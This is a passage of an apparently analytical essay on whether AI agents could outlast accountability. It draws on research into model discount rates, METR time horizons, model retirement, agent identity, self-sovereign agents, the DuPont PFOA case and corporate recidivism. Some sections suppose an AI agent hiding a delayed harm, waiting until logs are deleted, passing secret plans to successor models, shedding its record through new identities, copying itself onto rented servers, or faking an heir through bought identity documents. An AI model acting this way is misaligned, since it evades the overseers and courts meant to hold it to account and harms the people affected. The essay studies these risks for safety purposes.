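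Hyperbolic discounting has two opposite effects on a strategy of waiting. The discount rate falls with delay, so the distant future keeps more of its value than under exponential discounting, as Mazeika and colleagues emphasize. But the agent may also abandon its plans. Suppose it divides the value of money t years away by 1 + 0.2t. Today, it prefers $130 in year 12 to $100 in year 10, because these are worth $38 and $33 to it. When year 10 arrives, the $100 is worth $100 and the $130 only $93, so it takes the $100. An agent that plans to leave stolen money alone for decades could likewise spend it at the first opportunity.

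In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of patience inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On a standard questionnaire about money now or later, the language models they tested had daily discount rates three to eight times lower than people's, but they still discounted the future steeply. At those rates, $100 in six months is worth about $30 to the people and $56 to $77 to the models. It would be worth $94 to $98 to the models that Fish and colleagues tested.

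Qwen3-4B also failed a basic test of planning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and told it the money was needed by a deadline one to five years away. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger one about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of 29 other models, only some of the leading commercial ones got at least 95% of these choices right. The smaller Claude models in that group relied on a simple rule that stopped working at longer deadlines. An agent that fails this test is unlikely to work out whether a disease would begin before or after a log is deleted.

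Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the model's patience directly. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity as it worked, which more than tripled the odds of a long-term answer. Reversing the pattern shifted the model toward the short term, and applying the pattern too strongly made the text worse. If the method works on larger models, developers could one day make an agent more or less patient without retraining it.

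### Whose patience is it?

Fish and colleagues told each model that it was choosing for a user, so the answers may show only what the model considers good financial advice. A rate of 4% to 7% is close to what a cautious adviser might expect a person to earn by investing the $100.

The models could also follow a level of patience set by someone else. When Fish and colleagues specified a yearly rate between 1% and 20% in the prompt, the 15 models they tested followed it at least 94% of the time on average, even though the sums were nearly equivalent at that rate. A furniture company could therefore make its purchasing agent very patient by adding one sentence to the prompt. The patience that matters for outlasting accountability may then be the operator's, and measuring the model's default rate would reveal little about it.

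Mazeika and colleagues came closer to measuring the model's own preferences, since they asked which outcome the model itself would prefer. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompts could make models more or less future-oriented. The paper reports that the models that reasoned correctly about time also favored the future when they chose for themselves as AI decision makers.

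But all these choices were hypothetical. A model gives up nothing when it declines an imaginary $1,000, and it has no bank account to keep the money in. An agent that runs a real budget for months would be better evidence, because spending less now would leave it with more to spend later.

The four experiments also lacked a harm, an overseer and a penalty that becomes less likely over time. A direct test of the strategy would need all three. Researchers could offer two groups of agents the same forbidden gain, keeping a permanent log of one group's actions and deleting the other group's log after a known number of sessions. If the agents with the temporary log took the gain and used it only after the log was deleted, while the others left it alone, the agents would probably be responding to the timing of oversight.

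### A 27-hour horizon and a nine-year wait

The research organization METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks that mostly involve software. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in another 22 months.

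The exact figures are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the present figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours, but it would move the date for the 2,000-hour mark by only about four months.

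A 27-hour time horizon could be enough for the furniture case, even though nine years pass between the first adhesive order and the doctor's discovery. A time horizon measures how much work a model can do, and most of those nine years are spent waiting. Ordering a cheaper adhesive takes minutes. After that, the agent only has to leave the matter alone and, if it has set a gain aside, find the right note when the time comes, which a calendar reminder could mostly take care of.

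An agent would have to choose a harm that will surface late enough, then avoid giving it away through thousands of other decisions. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that long tasks are hard for agents because an agent keeps building on its own earlier output, so a small mistake near the start can spread through everything that follows. Vendo, the office purchasing agent, recorded purchases it had never made, and an agent with records like that could lose track of the harm it was hiding.

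Better models are making better use of their notes. In another part of their study, Fish and colleagues had agents do 100 rounds of purchasing, scheduling or pricing. Each round was a separate chat session, and the agents could write notes to read in later rounds. In the hardest scheduling task, where agents had to work out workers' preferences from feedback, GPT-4o scored 3.2% and the newer GPT-5 scored 90.5%. The higher-scoring models were less likely to propose an arrangement with a conflict they already knew about. This is still a long way from keeping a plan going for nine years, but having to start a new session is no longer much of an obstacle.

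### Models retire before managers do

Model retirement is a more serious problem for the strategy than lack of skill. Fish and colleagues couldn't finish testing Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google had retired it less than two years after its release. The furniture maker's managers left three and six years after the first adhesive order, so a model with the lifespan of Gemini 1.5 Pro would have been retired before either of them left.

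If an operator has a 50% chance of replacing the model behind an agent each year, the model has a 1 in 64 chance of lasting six years, which is how long an agent as patient as GPT-5 mini would need to profit from waiting. A model that expects these odds and cares only about its own future has no reason to wait. But a penalty in 2037 wouldn't deter it either, so frequent replacement doesn't necessarily prevent the harm.

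Having many copies improves a model's odds of survival. If 100 copies each had a 50% chance of being lost each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived six years would be 79%. Copies that run on their developer's servers are not independent, because the developer can retire them all on the same day. If anyone can download the model, someone can keep running it for as long as the hardware works. Developers may also preserve a retired model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and could restart it later.

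An aim can also pass from one model to the next. The operator usually wants the new model to take over the old one's instructions, files and unfinished work. The new model may also have similar values. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, probably because developers train them on overlapping data. Carlsmith considers shared values one of the more worrying possibilities, because a model that expects its successors to share its goals has less need to survive.

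Models with similar values can differ in patience. Fish and colleagues measured a discount rate of 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.3% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under the assumptions in the table, a long-delayed penalty deters the older model but not the newer one. A company that upgraded its purchasing agent from one to the other could remove this deterrent without knowing it.

A secret plan is harder to hand over to a new model than a budget. The old model has to leave a note, such as "don't buy fans until the workers' claims expire." The new model may refuse to follow it or report it to the managers. If investigators find the note, it is also strong evidence that somebody planned the harm. The longer the plan has to last, the more models have to read the note, and any of them could cause the plan to fail.

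If nobody planned the harm, there is no note recording a plan. The savings from the adhesive stay in the company's accounts, the bigger purchasing budget goes to whichever model places the orders in 2037, and the instruction to keep costs down still applies. An owner who deliberately gave the job to an agent also stays in place as the models are replaced. Model retirement is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a single AI model could scheme for decades, but a weak objection to the claim that an organization could benefit from the same delay.

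### Which agent does a record belong to?

If a new model takes over the old one's memory and budget, it isn't obvious that the new model should also take the blame. A human manager's body, name and memory stay together, but an operator can replace, copy or rename each part of an AI agent separately. In the story by Arbel and colleagues, the household agent with seventeen copies was already hard to trace after three months.

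Overseers could attach a record of misconduct to any of several things, and each has its own weakness:

| Record attached to | How the agent could escape it | Who might wrongly inherit it |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | It opens a new account | Whoever takes over the old account |
| Model version | The operator installs a newer model | Everyone else who uses the same model |
| Stored memory | Someone edits or deletes the memory | Copies that took no part in the harm |
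| Digital wallet | It moves its money to a new wallet | Whoever buys the old wallet |
| Human owner | The owner dies, sells the agent or disappears | An heir or buyer who knew nothing |

Companies can also change their names and legal forms, but an agent could do so within seconds and at almost no cost. Its old record might survive intact and still be useless, because nobody would connect it to the agent now applying for work.

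Counting offenses is difficult too. Suppose an agent makes two copies of itself, and over the next year each of the three overcharges a customer once. If first offenses get only a warning, an overseer who treats them as three agents will give two more warnings than if they were treated as one repeat offender. Treating all copies as one agent avoids this, but then one company's bad instructions would count against every other company that uses the same model.

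Giving each agent a permanent identity would only partly help. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, mention ERC-8004, a standard that gives agents an identity and reputation they can carry between services. An agent with a good record has good reason to use it, but one with a bad record would prefer to start again with a new identity, unless something ties its identity to a person or to money it can't afford to lose. If agents with bad records did start again, honest newcomers would suffer, as in Pei's model of erased records.

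### When nobody owns the agent

An agent's owner is usually the most reliable link to its past, and keeps what the agent gains. Qu and colleagues describe how an agent could come to operate without an owner, and distinguish four levels of independence. At the first, a person supplies the accounts and computing power and can stop the agent by withdrawing them. At the second, the agent earns enough to pay its own costs and keeps the money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which works with a digital key and needs no bank, but the company that hosts the agent can still shut it down.

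At the third level, the agent rents new servers and copies itself onto them. It survives as long as it can start new copies faster than others remove them. At the fourth level, it also rewrites its own tools and strategies when conditions change, and it no longer needs people to maintain it. Qu and colleagues call this a self-sovereign agent.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, mainly because agents don't earn money reliably. One agent they cite published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Some recent models cost around a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 for a nonstop week, so the agent might barely have covered that cost, with little left for servers, tools and failed attempts. The researchers point out that an agent needs only one profitable niche, and that it can be profitable some of the time and cover its costs from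 savings the rest of the time.

Unlike the furniture maker's agent, such an agent could keep its gains, because no owner could take the money away and no bank could close the account. But its wealth wouldn't be completely safe. If several copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can empty it. Hu and Fangting also note that the companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, can freeze them.

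Courts would have more trouble than token issuers. AI agents are not legal persons, so claims are brought against their developers or operators. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers. This approach works only if the developer is alive, known and within reach. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could give self-sovereign agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them, seize their funds or require them to carry insurance. People who helped to launch an agent or profited from it would remain liable, so that they could not keep the money by blaming the agent.

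Hu and Fangting consider what happens to an agent after its owner dies. Their paper is a work of speculative design, which explores a possible future by inventing a document from it. The agents they imagine run on a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together. When such an agent runs out of money, it freezes, and anyone who sends it funds can restart it, even decades later.

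Being frozen would be an almost ideal way for an agent to outlast accountability. A frozen agent has no running costs, makes no mistakes and attracts no attention while limitation periods run out, but it depends on somebody to restart it. The blockchain also keeps a practically unchangeable history of its payments, which largely closes one of the three channels of enforcement decay. An investigator in 2050 could still see what the agent paid for in 2028, but would have difficulty finding anyone to penalize. In one of the paper's fictional scenes, a family has a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address at which to serve them on the dead father's agent.

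The invented document is a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting then describe ways to get around it. Criminals could forge proof of an owner's death and take over the agents. Others could hide a real death, leaving an agent with a nominal owner and no supervision. In the last scenario, an agent buys identity documents, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names the resulting fake person as its heir, so that the registry eventually lists that fake person as its lawful owner. Hu and Fangting developed these scenarios in conversation with language models, so they illustrate what could go wrong but not how likely it is.

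Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, offers some observations of real agents. Its agents run on a blockchain with special hardware that can prevent even the person who launched them from reading or copying their keys. They have their own wallets and social media accounts, pay their costs by issuing digital tokens, and create successor agents. According to Hu and Fangting, who summarize an earlier study of the project, some agents survived under real market pressure, others died out, and some exploited the platform's rules. Successors came to behave differently from one another, and their views diverged after exposure to social media alone.

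Qu and colleagues are less impressed by projects of this type. Most earn money in only one way, usually by issuing joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in a platform's rules could end them.

The drift among the successors matters more for the strategy than the projects' finances do. If behavior and views can change this much between an agent and its successors, the agent that benefits from a delay could have quite different aims from the one that caused the harm.

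## Did delay make pollution pay for DuPont?

From 1951 to 2013 the American chemical company DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical, from its plant in West Virginia, where it made the nonstick coating Teflon. In 1984 its executives turned down a cheap way to reduce the harm, and DuPont made its largest payment for that harm 33 years later, in 2017. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the 1984 decision from thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. The paper's figures make it possible to check whether the delay made the pollution profitable.

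### The meeting in May 1984

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in the blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in rat fetuses, so DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA. Two of the babies had defects in their eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit, but didn't tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

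In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their own homes and from public fountains in the area, and the samples contained PFOA. In May the heads of nine business units met with the chief toxicologist and members of the legal and scientific staff. They had three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it and build an incinerator to cut emissions, or keep using it without one. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to continue without the incinerator. The company later more than doubled production.

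According to a memo from the meeting, the incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Replacing PFOA would have put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk, so the incinerator would have cost about 1% of the profit the company was protecting.

### Where the 19% comes from

Shapira and Zingales convert every cost into its value in 1984. They discount the penalties at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time. The incinerator's running costs would rise with prices, so they discount those at 5.6%, which is 9.8% minus expected inflation of 4.2%. At that rate, $1 million a year forever is worth about $18 million, which brings the cost of the incinerator to about $19 million.

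"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" estimates the harm to health at $369 million or more. This estimate covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and uses the low end of the scientists' ranges. It includes 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year, for example, but leaves out environmental damage and the suffering of survivors. Even if the incinerator had prevented only a tenth of this harm, it would have been worth building.

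DuPont's shareholders, however, would bear only the penalties. The table lists those that Shapira and Zingales count. They give a rounded total for the 1984 value, and the last column shows each payment discounted separately at their rate.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fine from West Virginia | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| 2001 | Settlement with the Tennants, a farming family | Undisclosed | Unknown |
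| 2005 | Settlement with residents over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | About $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Federal settlement for failing to report risks | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | About $1.14 billion | About $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. A company that expected to lose this amount if caught would spend $19 million to avoid the risk only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 19%. Below that, shareholders could expect to do better if the company polluted. The calculation leaves out any loss of reputation.

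Giving up PFOA altogether would have left shareholders worse off even if punishment had been certain. Shapira and Zingales value the profits from using it at about $1.1 billion in 1984 dollars, or eleven times the penalties.

The timing of the payments made a large difference. If every payment had come ten years earlier, the penalties would have been worth about $255 million in 1984, and the break-even chance would have fallen to 7.4%. The result also depends on the interest rate. Shapira and Zingales mention in an appendix that ten-year government debt paid 13.5% in May 1984, arguably a better rate for valuing payments decades away. Using that rate throughout raises the break-even chance to about 27%.

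### Penalties that come late and penalties that never come

A low break-even chance would mean that the company needed to be almost sure of escaping, while a high one means that delay did much to make pollution pay. One way to separate the two is to ask what an owner who doesn't discount would have done. Shapira and Zingales don't make this calculation, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

For such an owner, the incinerator costs $30 million: $1 million to build and $1 million a year for 29 years, until DuPont stopped using PFOA. Dividing that by the $1.14 billion in penalties gives a break-even chance of about 3%. But DuPont paid the penalties in later dollars, which bought less. In 1984 dollars, the penalties come to roughly $540 million, which raises the break-even chance to about 6%.

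Suppose the executives think they have a 10% chance of being caught. At DuPont's discount rate, the expected penalty is about $10 million, less than the incinerator's $19 million cost, so the company pollutes. The patient owner expects to lose $54 million by polluting and builds the incinerator for $30 million. Polluting pays here only because the penalty comes late. If the chance is 2%, the patient owner's expected loss falls to $11 million, and both pollute because the penalty will probably never come.

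Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was almost certainly below 19%, because the large penalties followed from four unlikely events:

- The Tennants, whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found a lawyer through a family connection. Robert Bilott normally defended chemical companies, and his firm paid him a salary while he fought DuPont for almost twenty years.
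- DuPont's own lawyers had written frankly about PFOA in emails, without realizing that the company's servers kept them and that a court could demand them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they could prove that they were ill.
- Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 people took part, and an independent panel linked PFOA to six diseases.

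If the four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time. Each would have needed a chance of about two in three for the joint chance to reach 19%.

But multiplying all four probably understates the risk. DuPont agreed to the 2005 settlement before the blood tests, so at least part of that money depended on only the first three events. If all of it did, the expected penalty at 50% each rises from $6 million to $10 million in 1984 value, still well below the cost of the incinerator. The patient owner, who counts the same penalties in undiscounted 1984 dollars, would expect to lose between $34 million and $49 million and would build the incinerator. If each event had a 40% chance, however, even the patient owner would pollute. The delay could therefore have been decisive, but small changes in the odds would make it irrelevant.

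DuPont could also have been caught in other ways. A different lawyer might have sued, or another state might have tested its water. The argument shows how unlikely the particular events that led to DuPont's punishment were, but the chance that something would lead to punishment must have been higher.

### Three safeguards that needed the same information

Lawsuits, regulators and the fear of a bad reputation all failed at once in DuPont's case, though people tend to assume that only some of them will fail at any one time. According to Shapira and Zingales, they failed together because all three needed information that only DuPont and 3M had.

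People could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of, and DuPont's managers worked to keep PFOA unknown. An in-house lawyer ran workshops on what employees should not write down about it. When company scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." In 1994, executives received numbered copies of a memo on PFOA's effects and had to return them for shredding. After the lawsuits began, DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist destroyed his notes, and the judge ruled that the jury could assume the notes would have hurt the company's case.

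The federal Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, exempted chemicals already in use unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice that evidence had to come from the companies. DuPont reported PFOA under several different names. When it found PFOA above its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. The whole industry was underreporting. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that came forward, and it received about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

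People also moved between the two sides. The state regulator who signed the first agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont had hired to carry it out. Some of DuPont's lawyers went to work for the state regulator, and the company hired two former senior EPA officials to handle its dealings with the agency. For a chemist in that part of West Virginia, DuPont may have been the only employer worth considering besides the state regulator. A regulator who hopes for a job at the plant has a reason to be lenient even without a bribe or a job offer.

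Damage to reputation came too late to affect the people who had made the 1984 decision. Shapira and Zingales looked up the 29 directors who sat on DuPont's board that year. By 2003, when serious press coverage began, 19 had died or retired, and the press didn't connect the other ten with PFOA. Among the executives named in the internal documents, only the chief medical officer appeared in the coverage, although the medical department had wanted to stop. The documents don't show that the board took part in the decision, but investors would normally expect directors to suffer for a scandal of this size.

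Local newspapers could have reported the story earlier, but they depended on DuPont for advertising and on its employees as readers. The Tennants' neighbors shunned them at church. National journalists became interested only after the lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote.

### What the executives believed

The calculation shows that polluting could have made money for shareholders, but it is harder to establish whether the executives polluted for that reason. The memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low long-term exposure, so some executives may have expected no penalty because they thought the pollution was harmless. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt people. They also note that the memo left out important findings, and that executives repeatedly declined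 to pay for research that would have settled whether PFOA was harmful.

The article cites internal references to PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue" to show that the company expected a large penalty. It dates this remark to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the remark is poor evidence of what executives feared in 1984.

The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented all the penalties. By 1984 DuPont had been releasing PFOA for 33 years, and the chemical was already in the water. If cutting later emissions had avoided only half the penalties, the break-even chance would double to nearly 40%, and polluting would look even more profitable. The executives may have had another reason to refuse, since an incinerator could have drawn attention to a danger the company hadn't reported.

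DuPont is a single case, and Shapira and Zingales make no claim about how many companies behave this way. They chose it partly because the documents were available and partly because a respected company with a long-term outlook should have been among the least likely to do this. No such documents are available for companies that made the same bet and were never caught, or for companies that built the incinerator.

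Other researchers have since tested parts of the explanation. Shapira and Zingales cite work on corporate misconduct after local newspapers close, which supports their account of the press. They also cite a 2023 study by Atkinson, which found that legal fines don't deter pollution. These studies make the failures at DuPont look less unusual, but they don't test whether a longer delay by itself leads companies to do more harm.

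### The bills since 2017

PFOA belongs to a large family of long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, and DuPont and its successor companies are still paying for them. DuPont moved the business to a new company, Chemours, shortly before losing the first personal lawsuit. In June 2026, the Justice Department's *Chemours Agrees to $450M Landmark Settlement Agreement for Releases of PFAS* announced a civil penalty of $22.5 million for Chemours. Including pollution controls and clean drinking water, the settlement will cost more than $450 million. It covers four plants, including the one in West Virginia, and does not resolve DuPont's own liability.

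Two state settlements followed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal court approves settlements that will pay New Jersey $2.5 billion* (2026) reports that DuPont and related companies will pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years and carry out cleanup worth $1.2 billion. In September they settled with North Carolina. Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026) puts that settlement at $455 million, while the state's announcement, NCDOJ's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Secures Nearly $600M from DuPont/Chemours* (2026), puts it at $590 million.

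Most of this money is for other plants and other chemicals, so it doesn't belong in the 1984 calculation, but including all of it gives an upper limit on its effect. The three deals total at most about $3.1 billion. If the companies paid everything in 2026, that would add about $60 million to the 1984 value of the penalties, because at a 9.8% discount rate a dollar paid in 2026 was worth two cents in 1984. The break-even chance would fall from 19% to 12%. For the owner who doesn't discount, it would fall from 3–6% to 1–2%.

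More claims are coming. *Wood Co. residents sue Chemours for PFAS from landfill* (Dickerson, 2026) reports a proposed class action over a landfill near the same West Virginia plant. In August 2026, a federal appeals court also upheld the EPA's decision to list PFOA as a hazardous substance under the main federal cleanup law, according to *D.C. Circuit Upholds PFAS Superfund Designations, Raising Liability Considerations for Manufacturers* (Frantz Ward, 2026).

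The later payments also weaken one of the original arguments. In a summary of the 2017 version of their paper, Shapira and Zingales supported their low estimate of the risk by noting that 3M had escaped heavy liability for the same chemical. 3M has since agreed to pay New Jersey $400 million to $450 million over PFAS, so a company that seems to have escaped accountability may still be penalized later.

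### What an AI-run organization would do differently

Like DuPont, an AI-run organization would know more about its own conduct than anyone outside, and could decide what to record. DuPont needed a lawyer, workshops and the cooperation of its staff to keep knowledge of PFOA off paper, while an AI-run organization might only need to change a logging setting. But agents usually work together through written messages, so an investigator who reached those messages before they were deleted could find far more than Bilott did.

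The difficulty would be getting to the records before they were deleted. The 1984 memo still existed when lawyers went looking for it about two decades later. Under the furniture maker's three-year deletion rule, it would have been gone by 1987, and nobody could have reconstructed the choice between the three options.

DuPont's secret also came out partly because an employee at 3M reported concerns about the chemical to the regulator. 3M then announced that it would stop making the chemical, and the announcement led Bilott to PFOA. An AI-run organization would have few employees who could make such a report. Its agents might report a harm if their developer had trained them to, but copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice, so a thousand of them could offer less protection than a dozen chemists who might judge the harm differently.

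DuPont's case is better evidence about companies that discount heavily than about patient agents, because a patient agent discounts a delayed penalty less. At 4.9% a year, the discount rate that Fish and colleagues measured for GPT-5, an agent in DuPont's position would have broken even on polluting if the chance of punishment was roughly 7% to 9%. At somewhat higher chances, it would have built the incinerator even though DuPont's shareholders were better off without it. Polluting would have paid for a patient agent only if it had a real prospect of escaping the penalty altogether.

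DuPont never had that prospect for long, because PFOA stayed in the water and in people's blood, where scientists could measure it decades later. Standards also tightened. The EPA's limit for PFOA in drinking water is now 4 parts per trillion, 250 times stricter than the guideline DuPont had abandoned as too low. By contrast, if a purchasing agent overcharges customers or a hiring agent unfairly rejects good applicants, the only evidence may be in the organization's own files.

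DuPont also still had the money to pay when the claims arrived. A small AI-run company that passed its profits on to its owner every year might have no assets left for claimants to collect after 33 years.

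## Do companies reoffend, and does their record follow them?

DuPont's case covers one decision by one company, but criminologists have followed thousands of companies for years. Their studies offer some evidence on recidivism, meaning offending again after a court or agency has penalized or settled an earlier offense. Companies are the closest existing equivalent of a persistent agent because they can outlive everyone who works for them and the law already punishes them in their own name. If outlasting accountability were common, long-lived companies would be a likely place to find it.

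### A few companies commit most of the offenses

*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of corporate offending, each covering at least five years. Most are American and concern large public companies. In 27 of the studies, researchers followed the same companies throughout.

A minority of companies commits a disproportionate share of offenses. In a Dutch study of 567 companies that handle dangerous substances, 11% committed 34% of the violations between 2007 and 2021. In a British study of 2,952 companies, about 18% committed half of the environmental offenses. In a study of 3,385 large American companies from 1996 to 2013, nearly 85% never or almost never faced an allegation, and fewer than 3% faced them often.

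Earlier offending often predicts later offending, partly because of where inspectors look. Kluin and colleagues point out that inspectors who find a serious violation usually return to check on it and may find others. The results also depend on whether a company is compared with other companies or with its own past. In a study of workplace safety, companies with more past violations also had more later ones than other companies did, even though the companies had fewer violations in later years. For example, a company that cuts its violations from ten to six still has more than one that goes from two to one.

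The evidence on whether enforcement reduces reoffending is mixed. Three of the studies found that new laws or certain penalties reduced it, while two found that penalties made little difference to environmental offenses. The earlier model of waiting assumes that offenders respond to expected penalties, but companies seem to do so only some of the time. An AI agent that calculates more consistently could respond more strongly, both to a penalty and to its decay over time.

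If companies learned to outlast accountability as they aged, older ones might offend more. One study found that older companies had more years with offenses, but that younger companies had a higher risk of offending after adjusting for other differences. Two more studies found that age made no difference to financial misconduct after adjusting for a company's complexity.

### When the chief executive leaves

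A 1997 study by Simpson and Koper, one of the 33, found that companies offended less after a change of chief executive and more under chief executives with a background in finance or administration. A new chief executive may have different priorities and little reason to protect a predecessor's secrets. But the change may not have caused the improvement, because boards often replace a chief executive during a scandal, when regulators are also paying attention.

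An organization run by one AI system has no obvious equivalent. The owner can install a new model, but if it takes over the old one's instructions, files and budget, the decisions may hardly change. The owner would probably also have to rewrite the instructions and ask the new model to review what the old one did. To check whether the new model decides differently, the owner could give it a sample of past decisions without revealing what the old model chose. If it also buys the cheaper adhesive and no fans, replacing the model won't solve the problem.

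Adding outsiders to the board may not help much either. A 1986 study in the review found no link between outside directors and companies' offending.

### Why the repeat rates differ

*Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) covers federal criminal cases against public companies in the United States from 2001 to 2018, including those that ended in a settlement. When cases about the same misconduct are counted as one, 51 of the 272 parent companies, or about 19%, had faced prosecution more than once.

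The repeat offenders were much larger than the one-time offenders. Their fines averaged $256 million, about twice as much, but came to only 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for one-time offenders. Relative to company size, fines were also lower for second and later offenses than for first ones.

A few tiny companies with huge fines could account for much of the 16.84% average. Lund and Sarin also acknowledge that large companies have more opportunities to offend and may attract more attention from prosecutors. Their figures fit the idea that large companies can treat fines as a business expense, but don't prove it.

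Many large companies avoid a conviction by making an agreement with prosecutors. The company pays a fine, promises to reform and not to break the law again, and is usually free of the case after two or three years. In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Claypool (2019) found 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after such an agreement. All but two had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies, and 24 of the 38 received at least one further agreement. The Justice Department had penalized a company for breaking its promise in only seven of the 535 agreements made since 1992.

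Repeat offenders are less common among companies prosecuted for bribing foreign officials than in the Justice Department's corporate settlements overall. Today's General Counsel's *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (2021) counts 13 repeat offenders among the 240 companies that American authorities had prosecuted under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, or about 5%. WilmerHale's *The Corporate Crime Advisory Group Has Spoken* (2022) puts repeat offenders at 10% to 20% of the department's corporate settlements. The rate in court sentencing is about as low as the one for bribery. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows that only 2 of 36 organizations, or about 6%, received a higher culpability score because of their history in fiscal year 2025.

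| Source | What counts as a repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lund and Sarin | A second federal criminal case of any kind, 2001–2018 | 19% of companies |
| WilmerHale | A settlement with a company that has a record | 10–20% of settlements |
| U.S. Sentencing Commission | An earlier penalty for similar misconduct, within ten years | 6% of organizations |
| Today's General Counsel | A second foreign bribery case | 5% of companies |

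These rates differ partly because they measure different things. Lund and Sarin would count a bank that launders money and later helps clients evade taxes as a repeat offender, but a count of repeat foreign bribery would leave it out.

Undetected crime also has a large effect on the measured rate of reoffending. Suppose every company that pays bribes does so twice, with a 10% chance of being caught each time. The authorities then catch 19% of the companies at least once, but only 1% both times. About 5% of the companies they catch look like repeat offenders, although all of them are. If the chance of detection is 30%, about 18% look like repeat offenders. Detection alone could therefore explain the whole gap between the reoffending rate for foreign bribery and Lund and Sarin's rate.

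Detection and prosecution also change with politics. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Justice Department dropped about half of its open foreign bribery investigations after a review in 2025. If the department drops a company's second case, the company still counts as a one-time offender in the statistics.

The length of a study matters most when an offender waits a long time between offenses. A company that offends every twelve years and gets caught each time would appear as a repeat offender in only half of all 18-year periods, and never in a five-year study.

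### Do repeat offenders wait?

Most known repeat offenders don't seem to have waited to reoffend. Of Claypool's 38 companies, 12 faced a new criminal case before their earlier agreement expired, and another nine faced one within 18 months after it ended.

Banks show the same pattern. Using data collected by the law professor Brandon Garrett, Lund and Sarin list nine financial companies with more than one criminal case. The Swiss bank UBS, for example, had cases in 2009, 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2015. Of the 15 gaps between a company's consecutive cases, 12 are three years or less. Only one is longer than five years, an eleven-year gap between two cases against the British bank HSBC.

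In 2012, HSBC admitted helping to launder money for drug cartels, paid a $1.9 billion fine and made an agreement with prosecutors. The year after that agreement expired, it made another over currency fraud. In 2019, before the second agreement had expired, it made a third over helping American clients evade taxes.

But these are settlement dates, and the offenses themselves could have been closer together or further apart. A company that waited long enough might also never appear on such a list. A rise in new offenses just after an old one stops counting would be better evidence of deliberate waiting, but none of these studies tests for that. They show that many companies reoffend without waiting, but not whether others do wait.

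### How long does a record count?

A look-back period is how far back an authority goes when it counts earlier offenses against an offender. American judges use one when they calculate a company's fine. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), they start with a base fine, which is usually the largest of the company's gain, the loss it caused knowingly or recklessly, and a figure from a table. They then multiply it by a range that depends on the company's "culpability score."

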